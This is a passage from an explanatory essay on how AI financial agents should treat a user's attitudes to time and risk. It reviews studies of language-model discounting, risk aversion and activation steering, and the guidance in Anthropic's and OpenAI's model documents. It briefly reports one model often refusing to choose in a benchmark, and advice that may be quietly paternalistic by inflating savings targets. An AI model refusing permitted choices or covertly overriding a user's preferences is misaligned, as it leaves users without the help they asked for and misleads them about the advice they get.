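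A legal trustee has more power than an adviser. The trustee holds property for a beneficiary and can refuse a request for money if the terms of the trust allow it. Whoever set up the trust granted that power, often because the beneficiary was a child or likely to squander the money. Nobody has put the young man's bonus in trust, so the adviser is the better model for his AI. He could still give the AI some of a trustee's powers, for example by telling it to make him wait a week before any withdrawal from his retirement savings.

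### Copying attitudes to risk

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask a parallel question about risk. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries for it, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds couldn't choose correctly for both.

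Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two possible roles for such an assistant. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or tightly limits. These roles resemble the delegate and the trustee, except that a tool's developer makes the judgment in advance for all users. The right choice may depend on the job. For example, professional rules govern how lawyers serve clients, while personal assistants mostly work out terms with the people they serve.

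The analogy with time preference holds in one important way, because Kate's caution and the young client's impatience are both attitudes that can remain after everyone agrees on the facts. If Kate chose the mediocre restaurant only because she thought her chance of a table at the other was 10%, when it was actually 50%, a good assistant would tell her so. It would likewise correct the client's mistaken belief about survival.

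But Kate bears the consequences of her caution that evening, whereas the client's impatience mostly hurts a man of 65 who has no say in the decision. The two attitudes also overlap, so an AI that measures and copies both can count one of them twice. The person who treats a 99% chance as if it were 90.5% therefore discounts the first year at 10%, without any pure time preference. If an AI copied that 10% as impatience and then applied the same caution to the 1% risk, it would give next year's payment a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.905.

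Learning someone's attitude to risk is easier from their choices than from their instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and write instructions for an AI agent. The people then made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these correctly 74% of the time when given their earlier choices and 71% when given their instructions. With only two of the earlier choices, it was as accurate as with the instructions.

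The advantage of choices was largest for people who often showed patterns like the certainty effect. This is useful for a delegate, but if those patterns are mistakes, the agent that predicts them best will also repeat them most faithfully. When participants had to pick an agent to act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance.

An AI that learns nothing about its user falls back on its own attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to different degrees. They also trained an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance, and it matched them very precisely. So it is technically possible to train a model to copy a person's attitude to risk, at least for simple choices between investments.

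In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found less risk aversion in newer models. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate dislike of risk from diminishing marginal utility, but many of the newest models seemed to value a good in proportion to its amount. A model that valued the surgeon's income this way would leave out the growth term.

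### How language models choose between sooner and later

Researchers have given language models the same kinds of questions that economists give people, with mixed results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted money more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found the opposite with a standard questionnaire and newer models. They estimated that $100 in thirty days was worth at least $87 to the models and about $72 to people. The two studies asked different questions, so the difference in results may not be entirely due to the models.

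*Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic discount function, and the fit was better for larger models.

Some other models' choices make little sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, required less compensation for longer delays, while the larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a version of Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on which option was presented first. The best commercial models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

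*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) contains the test closest to acting for a person. Sixteen models chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. All but one chose fairly consistently. When the prompt gave the user's interest rate, the models followed it at least 90% of the time on average. When the prompt gave only the user's name, the name made no significant difference. Differences between models explained 98% of the variation in implied rates, so a user who doesn't state a rate will get the model's.

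A description of the user can also introduce a stereotype. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on a version of the marshmallow task. The odds of giving in were 8.7 times as high when a model played a child as when it played an adult, and 5.6 times as high when it played an older person. The paper calls the chance of giving in at each minute a "hazard", but this measures the model's impatience, not the risk that the reward won't arrive.

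Researchers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered parts of this activity in Qwen3-4B and traced the model's temporal preference mainly to layers 17 to 35. By adding a pattern associated with long-term answers, they made a long-term answer 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did something similar with the larger Qwen3-32B. They subtracted the model's average activity on short-term answers from its average activity on long-term ones. While the model answered questions about money, they added this difference to push it towards the long term or subtracted it to push it towards the short term. The payment needed for the model to choose a ten-year wait was over 56 times as large when it was pushed towards the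 short term as when it was pushed towards the long term, a gap of about 40 percentage points in the yearly discount rate.

It isn't clear what this adjustment changes. Mráz and Shenk note that the long-term answers they used were often also more abstract and less urgent. Pushing a model towards the short term might increase its impatience or lower the probability it assigns to the later payment arriving, and either could lead to the same choices. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the payer's reliability or the user's life expectancy separately from the delay. None of these studies did so, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave risk to future work.

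Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating hazard from impatience. In *AI Financial Advice*, they asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers. They then calculated the discount factor that would make an ideal saver behave the same way. Their model of saving already includes mortality, uncertain income and risk aversion, so the discount factor should reflect only what those factors don't explain.

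The discount factor was 1.034 a year, so the advice gave next year's utility more weight than this year's. With a structured prompt that supplied full financial details, the factor fell to 0.990, a discount rate of about 1%. This is still a remainder, because Choukhmane and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.2 how long it expected people to live, and the advice relied heavily on rules of thumb. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%.

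They suggest that the advice may be paternalistic, setting a high target because people tend to fall short. A client who followed it exactly would then save too much. At a factor of 1.034, the young man's utility at 65 would count 3.4 times as much as his utility now, and with the life table's 80% chance of surviving to that age, he would save $7,338 of his bonus. This is only a rough guide, because the 1.034 estimate assumes much stronger risk aversion than an η of 1. If an AI inflates a target for this reason, it should tell the client, who may be better than the average person at following plans.

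### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a choice but should generally go along with it, and it should lean towards respecting a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person. The constitution warns against flattery and paternalism, and it accepts users' reliance on Claude where they would endorse it on reflection.

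The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly direct the assistant to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, then respect the user's final decision. They also direct it not to flatter users or simply agree with them.

Under either document, an AI should probably tell the young client that he is underestimating his chances, then let him save $2,000 if he still wants to. The documents are less useful when an agent manages his money for months without talking to him. The agent has to use a discount rate in every decision, and neither document specifies one. Unless the client has stated a rate, the agent will use whatever rate the model happens to have.
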